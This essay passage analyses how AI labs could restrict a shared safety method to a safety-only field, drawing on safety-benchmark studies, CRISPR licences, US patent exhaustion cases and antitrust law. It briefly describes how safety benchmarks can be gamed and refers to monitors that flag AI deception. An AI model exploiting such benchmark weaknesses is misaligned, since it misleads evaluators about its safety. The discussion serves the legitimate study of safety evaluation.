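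The list works best for adversarial prompts, because attacking a rival's system is a distinct act. It works less well for training. Item (a) stops B from collecting comparisons of computer code, but the missing-spreadsheet comparisons might still make B's coding assistant more reliable, since the same model writes the code. The list also doesn't cover uses the lawyers didn't think of, such as using a probe to cut costs or a classifier to suppress competitors' names.

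Lab C would be the least satisfied. It objects to faster progress in general, which is difficult to put on a list.

### Measured effect

The last version ignores what B meant to do and looks at what happened:

> Licensee may use the Method on a commercial model only if the Method raises the model's Safety Score by at least 5 points and its Capability Score by no more than 2 points, compared with the same model trained without the Method.

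The evidence is two sets of test scores, but B requires training a second model for comparison. That might be affordable for a method used only in a short final stage of training, like InstructGPT's. For a method used throughout training, the comparison could double the cost of training.

The clause can also work against safety. If the method raises safety by 12 points and capability by 4, B must discard the safer model or find a way to make it less capable.

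A probe or a set of prompts does not change a model by itself, so neither would raise the Safety Score. The classifier could raise it without changing the model. In tests reported by *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The contract would therefore have to say whether the scores describe the model or the whole product. It should also require the product to keep answering harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would look perfectly safe.

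| Boundary | Human-feedback training | Probe | Adversarial prompts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fails: one run serves both purposes | Weak: the same readings can catch deception or cut costs | Weak: a safety test can double as research on a rival | Fairly good: commercial filtering usually needs different examples |
| Activity | Bans it completely | Good for monitoring, but B may use readings to choose a product | Good for testing, but prevents repairs | Good, if monitoring includes blocking |
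| System | Clear, but customers get no benefit | Clear, but cannot watch models in public use | Weak: lessons carry over to products | Clear, but nearly pointless without customers |
| Measured effect | Testable with a second training run, but bars a method that helps both | No change in the model to measure | No change until someone trains on them | Good, if the test covers the whole product |
| Forbidden uses | Catches named training data, but not general improvement | Misses cost-cutting unless listed | Good: attacking a rival is a distinct act | Misses commercial filtering unless listed |

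No version works well for human-feedback training, which is probably the most valuable of the four techniques. The other three can stay outside the model, where a contract can treat them as separate tools. The labs would therefore do better to write a field for each technique than to look for one definition of safety for all four.

### Can a test score separate safety from capability?

A measured-effect clause needs a safety test whose scores do not simply rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, met that condition. The title is the paper's term for passing off an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

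They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put the test scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

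The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models and two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. A result of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main US college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

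Several well-known safety benchmarks were almost as closely tied to capability. The figure was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores conversations by how well people would like them. For benchmarks of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the figures were between −28% and −43%. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, the figure was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The paper concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks often captured general capability.

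The calibration results pose the biggest problem for drafting a contract. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One standard measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it partly measures accuracy. If the contract only said "calibration", lab A and lab B could each choose the measure that helped its case.

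Ren and colleagues' models are at least two years old, and newer studies give different numbers. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in that study, was among the least safe.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such figures can change substantially with the models tested and the measure used. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model judges whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. A measure that also counted unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 across the same 20 models.

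These tests are also easy to game. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models on R-Judge's headline score. AgentHarm, which asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a method that only made a model less capable could appear to improve its safety. A contract that relied on benchmarks would have the same weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings across them.

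Even a stable correlation across many models would not show what one method did to one model, which is what the labs need to know for the contract. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that, across ten models in ten languages, higher accuracy on a general test went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, so the apparent link came almost entirely from differences between models and between languages.

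Suppose the labs nevertheless agree to count only safety benchmarks with a capability correlation below 40%. If they also fix the list of models, the measure and the date, two experts should get the same answer about which benchmarks qualify. That would settle some disputes. For example, B could not claim a safety gain on TruthfulQA just because it had trained a bigger model.

The threshold wouldn't show that B had used the method or that the method had changed the scores. It also wouldn't show that the method was commercially harmless, because a low correlation describes the test rather than the method. Training that makes a model resist jailbreaks might also make it better at following a bank's instructions. The two-point cap on capability deals with this directly, but only for abilities that the Capability Score covers.

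Researchers can avoid some of these problems by holding the model constant when they compare safety methods. Ren and colleagues thought such norms had been weak because later researchers ignored them. A contract could be more effective, since a lab that ignored it would be in breach. But a lab with a product at stake would still have an incentive to look for a favourable test. It would be safer for a committee to weigh the scores as evidence than to base the decision on them automatically.

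### What gene-editing licences exclude

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, controls important patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR and has put ethical limits in its patent licences for years. According to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, the institute has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, but it does not grant licences for editing the human germline, meaning changes that a person's descendants could inherit.

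Broad Institute and Blink Therapeutics' *License Agreement* (2018) shows how the exclusions work. It defines a permitted field, the prevention or treatment of human diseases by certain methods, and separately forbids three uses. Blink could not modify the human germline, which includes intentionally changing the DNA of human embryos or reproductive cells. It could not create gene drives, which spread a gene through a population of plants or animals by making offspring more likely to inherit it. It also could not modify tobacco plants, except to use them for research or to manufacture something other than tobacco products.

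Broad has similar rules for farming. Its licence to the seed company Monsanto forbade gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco research related to smoking, according to Scientific American. In *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, Rozen, who was Broad's chief business officer, explained that gene drives could disrupt ecosystems and that sterile seeds could force farmers to buy new seed every year.

These exclusions are easier to define than "safety" because they name distinct acts. A ban on editing embryos applies only to work with embryos, which a company that treats liver disease in adults doesn't need to do, so the company can obey the ban with almost no effect on its business. A scientist can test for a gene drive by checking whether offspring inherit a gene more often than the usual half of the time. Some licences set numerical limits, such as a label licence from Caribou, another gene-editing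 company, which excludes drug screening that involves more than 10,000 experiments a day.

Many people also already oppose the excluded uses. The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* bases such restrictions on "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus", but there is no comparable consensus against making AI better at office work.

A closer equivalent to the labs' clause would be a gene-editing licence that let a company make maize resist disease but barred it from increasing the harvest. Nobody could obey it, because healthier maize produces more grain. Even Broad's tobacco rule depends partly on purpose, since a researcher and a cigarette company might make the same edit. But cigarettes are a separate product that an inspector can find. The large number of licences shows that companies will accept exclusions like these, but Broad might still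 find it hard to prove a breach.

Harvard and MIT, which co-own some of the patents in the Blink agreement, made Broad their sole agent for licensing them, so one body controls the terms. Broad's arrangement with the seed company DuPont Pioneer was looser. Feedstuffs' *DuPont Pioneer, Broad Institute partner on CRISPR licensing in ag* reports that their joint licence excluded gene drives and tobacco products for human use, but each could still license its own patents separately. If the three labs chose the looser arrangement, each would have to repeat the exclusions in its own licences.

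### Who decides doubtful cases, and for how long?

No list will anticipate every use, so the labs need someone to make rulings. They might write:

> A panel of independent experts will decide within 30 days whether a proposed use is within the field, and will give written reasons.

A panel of outside experts is better than a committee of the labs' own staff, because rivals would have an interest in refusing one another's requests and could create an antitrust problem by studying one another's product plans. The panel would need confidential access to those plans and enough technical knowledge to recognise a coding project that someone had relabelled as honesty research.

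The contract must also specify whether B can go ahead with a disputed use during the 30 days. If B must wait, A can delay B's product by disputing every use. If B can go ahead, it may finish training before the panel rules, and the only reliable way to remove what a model has learned is to train it again. The labs could require B to wait before training but let it continue testing and monitoring, since it can stop those at any time.

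At least one leading lab has agreed to something similar. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, whichever came first. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032. That panel had to verify only one event, while the three labs' panel would regularly have to judge disputable training runs. The companies could also renegotiate the dates, and they updated their terms in April 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026).

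The panel should also be able to reclassify a method when its use changes. If developers started rewarding models for good probe readings, a probe could move from safety research into products, as human feedback did, and the panel might tighten the limit. If outsiders published an equally good method, the panel might remove the limit, since it would then hold back only the three labs. The Blink agreement leaves room for loosening a limit, because it refers to the possibility that Broad might later give notice that an otherwise forbidden application was permitted. A tighter rule should apply only to new training runs. Otherwise B would hesitate to use the method, for fear of having to withdraw a model that was lawful when B built it.

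Finally, the labs should choose an end date for the restriction. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, which is far too long for a limit on an AI technique. Three years with an option to renew seems more sensible, but the effect of that option depends on the voting rule. If renewal must be unanimous, B can end the limit by refusing. If a majority is enough, A and C can keep B bound for as long as they like.

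A limit with an end date only delays commercial use, because once it expires, lab B can train a commercial model with everything it has learned about the method. That may satisfy lab A, which mainly wants to keep its lead. Lab C would probably prefer a limit that ended when safety research had caught up, but then the labs would have to agree on how to tell when that had happened.

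## When a field limit binds licensees and their customers

Only the three labs sign the contract, and their customers may want to use a model for something the contract excludes. A patent can be enforced against people who did not sign. How far it can be enforced after a product is sold depends mostly on a few Supreme Court cases about rubber, amplifiers, eyeglass lenses, computer chips and printer cartridges.

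### From rubber cloth to cinema amplifiers

Charles Goodyear held patents on vulcanised rubber and the process of making it. In 1846 he licensed a man named Chaffee to use the material for coating cloth with decorative finishes. The licence gave no right to make contracts with the US government. The Providence Rubber Company later acquired Chaffee's rights and sold the government rubber blankets, coats and ponchos for the army and navy. In *Rubber Co. v. Goodyear* (1869), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the licence covered only the coated cloth, so the company had infringed Goodyear's patents.

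That case concerned a licensee's own conduct. The leading case on customers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938). AT&T owned patents on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which strengthen weak electrical signals. The same amplifier could work in a home radio or a cinema sound system. Two AT&T subsidiaries, Western Electric and Electrical Research Products, held exclusive licences for the cinema business. About fifty other manufacturers had non-exclusive licences for home and hobby radio.

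One of the fifty was the American Transformer Company, whose licence allowed it to manufacture amplifiers and "to sell only for radio amateur reception, radio experimental reception and radio broadcast reception". But it sold some to General Talking Pictures, which leased sound equipment to cinemas in competition with AT&T's subsidiaries. American Transformer knew the amplifiers were going to cinemas, and General Talking Pictures knew the licence did not allow the sale. The licence also required a notice on each amplifier listing the permitted uses. American Transformer attached the notice to these amplifiers, though both companies intended to ignore it.

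AT&T owned the patents and, through Western Electric, also competed in the field it had closed to other manufacturers. In a related suit, *General Talking P. Corp. v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1937), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted that AT&T owned 98% of Western Electric's stock. Lab A would be in a similar position if it helped to write a licence that kept labs B and C out of lab A's best market.

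AT&T and its subsidiaries sued General Talking Pictures, which had signed no licence. The company argued that a patent owner cannot control a device after somebody has bought it in the ordinary way and paid the full price. In May 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to one. Justice Pierce Butler wrote that this had not been an ordinary purchase, because American Transformer "could not convey to petitioner what both knew it was not authorized to sell". American Transformer had infringed by selling outside its licence, and General Talking Pictures by leasing the amplifiers to cinemas.

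The Court then agreed to rehear the case on whether a patent owner can restrict the use of a product after an ordinary sale, and whether a notice attached to the product can do so. That November, Justice Brandeis's majority opinion in *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938) upheld the result without answering either question. Brandeis cited Goodyear's case as evidence that limited licences were an old practice, and reasoned that a sale outside the licence had the same effect as a sale by an unlicensed company. Because General Talking Pictures knew the sale was outside the licence, its position was no better than if it had built the amplifiers itself without permission.

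Justice Hugo Black dissented both times, the second time with Justice Stanley Reed. In Black's view, the majority had treated a breach of contract as patent infringement. American Transformer had the right to make the amplifiers and owned the ones it sold. If it broke its contract, AT&T could sue it for breach, but General Talking Pictures had promised AT&T nothing. The amplifiers were also a standard type that worked in any field. Black argued that if General Talking Pictures had changed its mind and never put them in a cinema, the two companies' intentions at the time of sale could not have made them infringers.

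Black also quoted Thomas Jefferson, who had served on the first US patent board and thought that the owner of a screw for crushing plaster should be free to crush corn-cobs with it. He objected that AT&T, General Electric and the Radio Corporation of America had pooled their patents and divided the fields of the electrical industry among themselves. In *Hartford-Empire* (1945), the Court condemned a division of markets among glassware companies, but under antitrust law rather than patent law.

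Black's view of what a buyer owns has largely prevailed for sales that comply with a licence, but not for sales that break one.

### What an authorised sale ends

Under patent exhaustion, someone who buys a patented item in an authorised sale may use, repair or resell it without infringing the patent. The rule is harder to apply to the many patents that cover combinations of parts, or methods, rather than finished objects.

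In *United States v. Univis Lens Co.* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether selling an unfinished product exhausts the patent on the finished one. Univis had patents on bifocal and trifocal lenses. Its licensed manufacturer fused pieces of glass into rough blanks, and other licensees bought the blanks and ground them into lenses. Univis set the prices at each stage. When the government brought an antitrust suit, Univis argued that its patents entitled it to set those prices, because the patented lens did not exist until a licensee ground the blank. The Court held that selling a blank exhausted the patent on the finished lens, because the blank already contained the essential feature of the invention, the fused glass, and was useless for anything but making the lens. Univis therefore lost its defence.

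The labs' patent would cover a method, so the more important case for them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008). LG owned patents on ways of managing data inside a computer, and it licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used them. Quanta bought Intel's chips and combined them with memory and wiring from other suppliers to build computers. LG sued Quanta, arguing that its method claims could never be exhausted because a method is a series of steps, which nobody can sell.

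All nine justices rejected this. Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that a method is not sold the way a machine is, but held that a product can embody a method. In an earlier case, the sale of a patented motor fuel had exhausted a patent on the method of burning it in an engine. Thomas also worried that if method claims were exempt from exhaustion, patent lawyers could evade the doctrine by rewriting almost any claim to a machine as a claim to what the machine does, leaving everyone who bought the machine open to a lawsuit.

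The Court asked whether Intel's chips had any reasonable use other than carrying out the patented methods, and whether they contained everything inventive about those methods, so that the buyer had only to add standard parts. The chips did nothing until connected to memory, and Quanta had connected them as Intel specified. The sale therefore exhausted LG's patents, including the method claims.

Neither case settled what happens when the patent owner sells a finished product with an express restriction. In *Automatic Radio v. Hazeltine* (1950), a lawyer reminded the Court that it had considered the question twice in *General Talking Pictures* without answering it. The Court answered it in 2017, in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*.

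Lexmark sold some of its printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost seven to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented only about cartridges that Lexmark had first sold abroad. In the opinion, as quoted by the Essential Patent Blog, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the restriction may have been clear and enforceable as a contract, but held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge.

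That seemed to contradict *General Talking Pictures*, because a patent owner could impose a limit by licensing a manufacturer but not by selling the product itself. Mann's *Federal Circuit loses again* (2017) sets out the Court's answer. A sale transfers ownership of an object, and later owners should not have to worry that an old patent claim still attaches to it. With a licence, the patent owner only gives up some of its right to sue, and it can give up as little as it likes.

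Roberts then distinguished two kinds of sale by a licensee:

- If the licensee sells outside its licence, the patent owner has not authorised the sale, so the patent survives it. In *General Talking Pictures* the owner could therefore sue the licensee, and also the buyer, who knew about the breach.
- If the licensee complies with its licence, the law treats the sale as if the patent owner had made it. The owner's patent rights in that item end, whatever restrictions the buyer has accepted.

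Suppose a manufacturer has a licence to sell computers only to individuals for non-commercial use. It sells one to a customer who signs a promise not to use it in business, and the customer later breaks that promise. Under Roberts's opinion, the only claim is for breach of contract, because the manufacturer did what its licence required. A field limit can therefore control the sales a licensee makes, but the patent holder cannot use patent law to enforce it against a buyer who changes the use afterwards.

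Mann expected the ruling to make it "harder, much harder" for technology companies to keep their existing networks of restrictions. The line it draws looks a little arbitrary, since the same forbidden use may or may not infringe depending on what happened at the point of sale. The best defence of it is that later buyers could not check the original terms for every part of what they buy. Roberts gave the example of a garage that restores used cars, each with thousands of parts, and cited an estimate that a smartphone might use 250,000 patents. The defence is weaker for an AI model that passes straight from a lab to a bank with its own lawyers, but exhaustion applies automatically, even to well-advised buyers.

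### What lab A might do with the method

Suppose the labs have moved their patent to a separate company, the owner, which licenses each of them. The patent is valid and claims a training method. Under the licences, the labs may use the method only to train monitors, which are models that read another AI system's work and flag signs of deception, and they may sell those monitors for that purpose. They may not use the method to train office assistants. This time, lab A wants to break the limit.

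The Supreme Court's exhaustion cases have all concerned physical things. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to a trained model, so some of what follows is prediction.

**Lab A trains an office assistant for its own staff.** This is the owner's easiest case. A has carried out the patented steps for a purpose outside its licence, as the Providence Rubber Company did, and exhaustion does not arise because nobody has sold anything. Calling the project research would not help A. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit confined the experimental-use exception to amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, and held that even a university's research could fall outside it. The law here is settled, but the owner would still have to find out what A had done on its own computers.

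**Lab A sells access to the office assistant.** A keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests and get answers. A has still infringed by training the model, and its income from the assistant would help the owner argue for a larger royalty. The customers are in a much better position than General Talking Pictures was, because the labs' patent covers only training. A customer doesn't infringe by asking the assistant to summarise a report, even if they know the licence terms. Using one of the amplifiers in a cinema did infringe, because AT&T's patents covered the amplifiers themselves.

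The exception is a customer who does more than use the product. If a bank pays A to train an assistant for it, knowing that the training will infringe, the bank may be liable for inducing the infringement. To hold ordinary customers liable, the owner would need an additional patent claim that covered running the trained model, and that claim would face difficulties under the rule against patents on abstract ideas.

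**Lab A sells the assistant's weights.** Say two banks each buy a copy, and only one knows about the field limit. The owner must first show that the banks are doing something the patent covers, and a claim that covers only the training method probably isn't enough. Section 271(g) of the Patent Act might help, because it prohibits selling or using in the United States a product made by a patented process, even if the process was carried out abroad. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited that provision to physical goods, not information. Weights are a list of numbers, which looks a lot like information. The owner could reply that they function like a machine, and it is unclear how a court would respond.

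If the patent also covers running the model, the bank that knew of the limit is in the same position as General Talking Pictures. It bought something it knew A had no right to sell, so under law that is about as settled as any in this area, the bank infringes by using it.

Whether the other bank is liable is unsettled. Roberts summed up *General Talking Pictures* as the principle that a sale without the patent owner's authority cannot exhaust the patent. An innocent buyer would then be liable, since people can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists. But Roberts also wrote that the owner could sue the buyer in that case "only because the purchaser participated in the licensee's infringement", which an innocent buyer has not done. The argument for liability seems stronger because it follows from ordinary patent rules, but the bank's lawyers would rely on the quoted sentence. It is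 also unclear whether the owner could improve its case by writing to the bank after the purchase, because General Talking Pictures knew the facts before it bought.

A notice attached to the weights cannot preserve patent rights after an authorised sale, as the Lexmark case established, but after an unauthorised sale it is evidence that the buyer knew the sale was outside the licence. It is good evidence only if the field is clear. Cinema use is plainly different from home radio use, but a bank that read "for safety purposes only" might honestly think that an assistant trained to be truthful about the bank's accounts qualified.

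**A buyer uses a properly licensed model for another purpose.** Lab A trains a monitor, as its licence allows, and sells the weights to a bank that intends to check its AI systems for deception. A year later, the bank discovers that the monitor can write decent financial reports and starts using it to write them.

The owner should lose a patent suit against the bank whether or not the patent covers the model. If it covers only training, the bank has not infringed it, because the bank has not trained anything. If it also covers the model, A's authorised sale has exhausted it. The outcome is therefore more certain than the reasoning, because a court would have to decide for the first time whether a model's weights embody the method used to train it. Intel's chips performed LG's methods each time someone switched on the computer, but a training method is finished before the customer receives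 the model.

The owner's best reply is that there was no sale. Software companies often say they license copies rather than sell them, and a court would have to decide whether the bank owned its copy of the weights. Giving the weights away could have the same effect as selling them. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that a company had exhausted its patent rights in blood glucose meters that it gave away. The answer would also change if A and the bank had planned the financial reports from the start, because A's licence did not allow it to sell a monitor for that purpose.

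Exhaustion would free only the copy that the bank bought, so the bank could not use the patented method to train a second model. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who bought patented soybeans could not grow and save new generations of them without permission. Copying a model's weights resembles growing another soybean, but the comparison supports the patent owner only if the patent covers the model as well as the training.

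### The reward model as a lens blank

The owner can also lose control of the method, less obviously, through a licensee's sales. If the patented technique resembles RLHF, one of its parts is a reward model, which scores answers during training. Suppose the licence lets lab A sell reward models to other companies that train monitors. A sells one to company D, which has no agreement with the owner and uses it to train an office assistant.

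The owner seems to have a good claim because D has carried out patented steps. But D can compare the reward model to a lens blank. If the reward model contains everything inventive about the method and D has added only ordinary reinforcement learning, the authorised sale may have exhausted the patent for any training D does with the model. D can make this argument under *Quanta* even though the patent covers only a method.

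The owner could answer that a reward model has other reasonable uses. For example, D might use its scores to pick the best of ten answers from an existing model, without training anything. LG could not make that argument about the chips in its case, which were useless outside a computer that carried out LG's methods. The argument seems fairly good if the patent covers only training, but the labs would be unwise to depend on it. The Essential Patent Blog concluded from *Lexmark* that patent owners have a reason to license the makers of finished products rather than the suppliers of components. Here that would mean refusing every lab permission to sell the reward model separately.

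Selling access instead of weights avoids most of these problems. Customers never get a copy, so no copy is sold that could exhaust the patent, and lab A can close the account of a customer who uses a monitor for something other than safety. The leading labs already sell their best models this way for other reasons. A group that wanted a field limit to last would probably do well to make access-only sales a condition of the licence, although outsiders could then no longer run or inspect a monitor on their own machines, which is a real drawback for a safety tool.

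### Licence scope and contractual promise

All of this assumes that the field limit defines what the owner has permitted. Compare two clauses that a businessperson might think were the same:

> The Owner licenses Lab A to carry out the Method only to train Monitors, and grants no licence for any other use.

> The Owner licenses Lab A to carry out the Method. Lab A promises to train only Monitors.

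Under the first clause, lab A has no permission to train an office assistant, so training one is infringement. Under the second, A has permission for any use but breaks a promise by training the assistant. The owner can then sue A for breach of contract but not for infringement, and it generally has no claim against a bank that buys the assistant from A. The decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* depended on the same distinction in a copyright licence.

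The remedies for patent infringement and breach of contract also differ. A patent owner that wins is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty, and the judge may award up to three times the damages. For a breach of contract, the owner normally has to prove its own loss. But a contractual promise may survive a ruling that the patent is invalid, particularly if it also covers know-how that A received in confidence.

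LG's licence to Intel shows the risk of putting a limit in a separate agreement rather than in the patent licence. LG did not want the licence to cover computers that combined Intel's chips with other companies' parts, and it required Intel to tell customers so in writing. But that requirement was in a separate agreement, which said that breaching it would not end the patent licence. The licence let Intel sell its chips to anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that Intel's authority to sell did not depend on the notice or on whether customers obeyed it. LG had not sued for breach of contract, and the Court expressed no opinion on whether it could have.

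The placement of "only" in a licence can also matter. Black read American Transformer's licence as permission to make amplifiers for any purpose but sell them only for some. Brandeis treated the company as an infringer both when it made amplifiers for cinemas and when it sold them. AT&T could tolerate the ambiguity because its patents covered both making and selling. The labs' patent clearly covers only training, so a licence that let lab A train whatever it liked and restricted only its sales might leave the owner with no infringement claim. The word "only" should therefore limit the permission to train.

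It is sensible to use both forms in one document. The grant would cover only training for monitors, and A would separately promise to stay within it. The licence could also allow A to sell weights only to customers who first sign a promise about their use that the owner may enforce. If A sells without getting the signature, it has sold outside its licence, and the owner may still be able to enforce the patent. If the bank signs and then breaks its promise, the owner has a contract claim against the bank. But if the bank sells its copy to someone who has signed nothing, the owner will probably have no patent or contract claim against that buyer.

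## How US antitrust law treats a field limit agreed among rivals

A field limit that is valid under patent law can still be an illegal agreement between competitors. In *General Talking Pictures*, the Supreme Court confirmed that AT&T could keep other manufacturers' amplifiers out of cinemas, but it did not decide whether AT&T's arrangements with other large electrical companies violated the Sherman Act. The three labs would have to answer that question too, because they would write the limit together and then compete under it.

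How US antitrust law treats a field limit depends largely on whether the parties already competed in the fields being divided, even if the contract wording is identical. An inventor who licenses one company for trucks and another for boats gives each company a right it did not have before. If two established engine makers agree that one will stay out of trucks and the other out of boats, customers who could have bought either kind of engine from both companies lose that choice.

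### One owner or several rivals

*United States v. Studiengesellschaft Kohle* (1981) is a good example of an owner dividing the rights to its own invention. The chemist Karl Ziegler had patented a process for making certain aluminium compounds for the plastics industry. The labs' patent would also cover a process rather than a product. Ziegler gave one American company the right to sell what it made by the process, while other licensees could make the compounds only for their own use. The government sued and lost in a federal appeals court, because Ziegler could have refused to license the others at all, and anyone who made the compounds by a different process was still free to sell them.

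The glass industry is the standard example of rivals dividing a business among themselves. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Hartford-Empire* (1945), the Owens company controlled the first fully automatic bottle-blowing machine and licensed it so restrictively that many glassmakers faced ruin. Engineers then developed an alternative, the gob feeder, which supplied lumps of molten glass to the moulds. Companies with patents on gob feeders could have competed, but in 1916 two of them swapped exclusive licences instead, so that one controlled pressed and blown glass, such as light bulbs, and the other controlled bottles and jars.

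Over the next two decades they brought in the other large manufacturers. Owens joined in 1924. Hazel-Atlas, the second-largest container maker, fought patent suits until 1932, when it settled, paid $1 million and received a third of the net licensing income above $850,000 a year. Another company eventually got an exclusive licence for milk bottles. To keep prices up, the group refused to license newcomers, and the industry's trade association assigned production quotas. By 1938 the pool contained more than 800 patents, and 94% of the glass containers made in the country on feeders and forming machines came from licensed equipment.

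Justice Owen Roberts held that the companies had used their pooled patents to divide the industry's products among themselves and to keep up the price of unpatented glassware. The ruling is strong authority against a patent pool that controls an industry, but weaker authority against one field limit, because Roberts condemned the arrangement as a whole and did not say whether the 1916 swap would have been illegal by itself. He also repeated that a patent owner has no duty to use or license its invention, though the three labs would be deciding together rather than alone.

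A licence between just two competitors can violate antitrust law. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies sold courses for the bar examination, which law graduates must pass to practise, and for a few years they competed in Georgia. One then licensed its materials and brand to the other for use in that state and promised to stay out of Georgia, while the other promised to stay out of the rest of the country. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement illegal per se, without asking whether the licence had improved the course.

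The three labs' situation falls somewhere between those of Ziegler and the bar-course companies. The labs already compete to sell office assistants, so a promise about office assistants is a promise between rivals. But nobody has the new method until their project produces it. A lab that agrees not to use the method in its assistant gives up a possible improvement, whereas the company that left Georgia gave up an existing business.

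### What the agencies' guidelines say

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, have published guidelines on how they are likely to analyse such licences. According to the Justice Department's *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017), the agencies analyse intellectual property like other property, do not presume that a patent gives its owner market power, and regard licensing as generally good for competition. A memorandum from the law firm Cadwalader, *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026), described the guidelines as still current in February 2026. The guidelines do not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

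The guidelines recognize that field limits can have benefits. A licensee has more reason to invest in a market if other licensees cannot take advantage of its work there. An owner may also be more willing to license an invention if it can keep one market for itself. Lab A could make a similar argument, since it won't share its research if B and C can use it to catch up.

The public draft of the Justice Department and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2016) includes an example about an imaginary company, ComputerCo, that licenses its inventory management program. Some licences allow use only in hospitals and others only in group medical practices, at different royalties. The agencies would probably not object, because ComputerCo's customers do not compete with it in selling inventory programs and remain free to develop, use or sell any other program.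 The agencies kept the example in the final version, and Mondaq's *US DOJ and FTC Issue Updated Antitrust/IP Guidelines* found no significant differences between the two versions.

ComputerCo's licence gives the labs only limited reassurance, because the labs' licensees compete with one another. But like ComputerCo, the labs can leave everyone free to develop and sell alternatives. The agencies said their view of ComputerCo might change if it barred customers from using other inventory programs.

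The guidelines' main test compares competition under the licence with competition if there had been no licence. If none of the three labs would have developed the method alone before 2030, their customers lose little from the limit, since the office assistants are no worse than they would otherwise have been. But suppose lab A was six months from finishing a similar method and planned to use it in its assistant. If A abandons that work, joins the project and accepts the limit, its customers lose an improvement they would have had. The best evidence would be A's research plans from before the negotiations, so the labs' lawyers should read them before anyone signs.

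The agencies also consider competition in research itself. Clifford Chance's *The U.S. DOJ and FTC Issue Two Updated Antitrust Guidelines* (2017) explains that, in the final text, the agencies call the relevant areas "research and development markets" and analyse them separately from product markets. If only five organisations could plausibly solve a problem in AI deception and three of them merge their efforts, there are fewer independent attempts, which could slow safety research even if every lab honours the agreement.

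The agencies also have a safety zone for small arrangements. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they will not challenge a restriction that is not anticompetitive on its face if the parties together have no more than 20% of each market it significantly affects. If labs A, B and C had 30%, 25% and 15% of the sales of office assistants, their combined 70% would be far outside the zone. For research, the agencies can look instead for at least four other independent organisations with the means and the incentive to do comparable work. The labs might meet this test, given how many companies now train large models. An agreement outside the safety zone is not necessarily illegal, but the agencies would examine it in full.

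### When the rivals are also joint developers

Philips and Sony developed recordable compact discs together in the 1980s and 1990s. One problem was how a recorder would track its position on the disc while writing. Philips proposed an analogue method of encoding the position in the disc's groove, and Sony proposed a digital one. Engineers from both companies chose the Philips method, which they found simple and effective. The companies published technical standards, known as the Orange Book, and licensed their patents together. The licence had a field limit that allowed manufacturers to use the patents only for discs that met the Orange Book standards.

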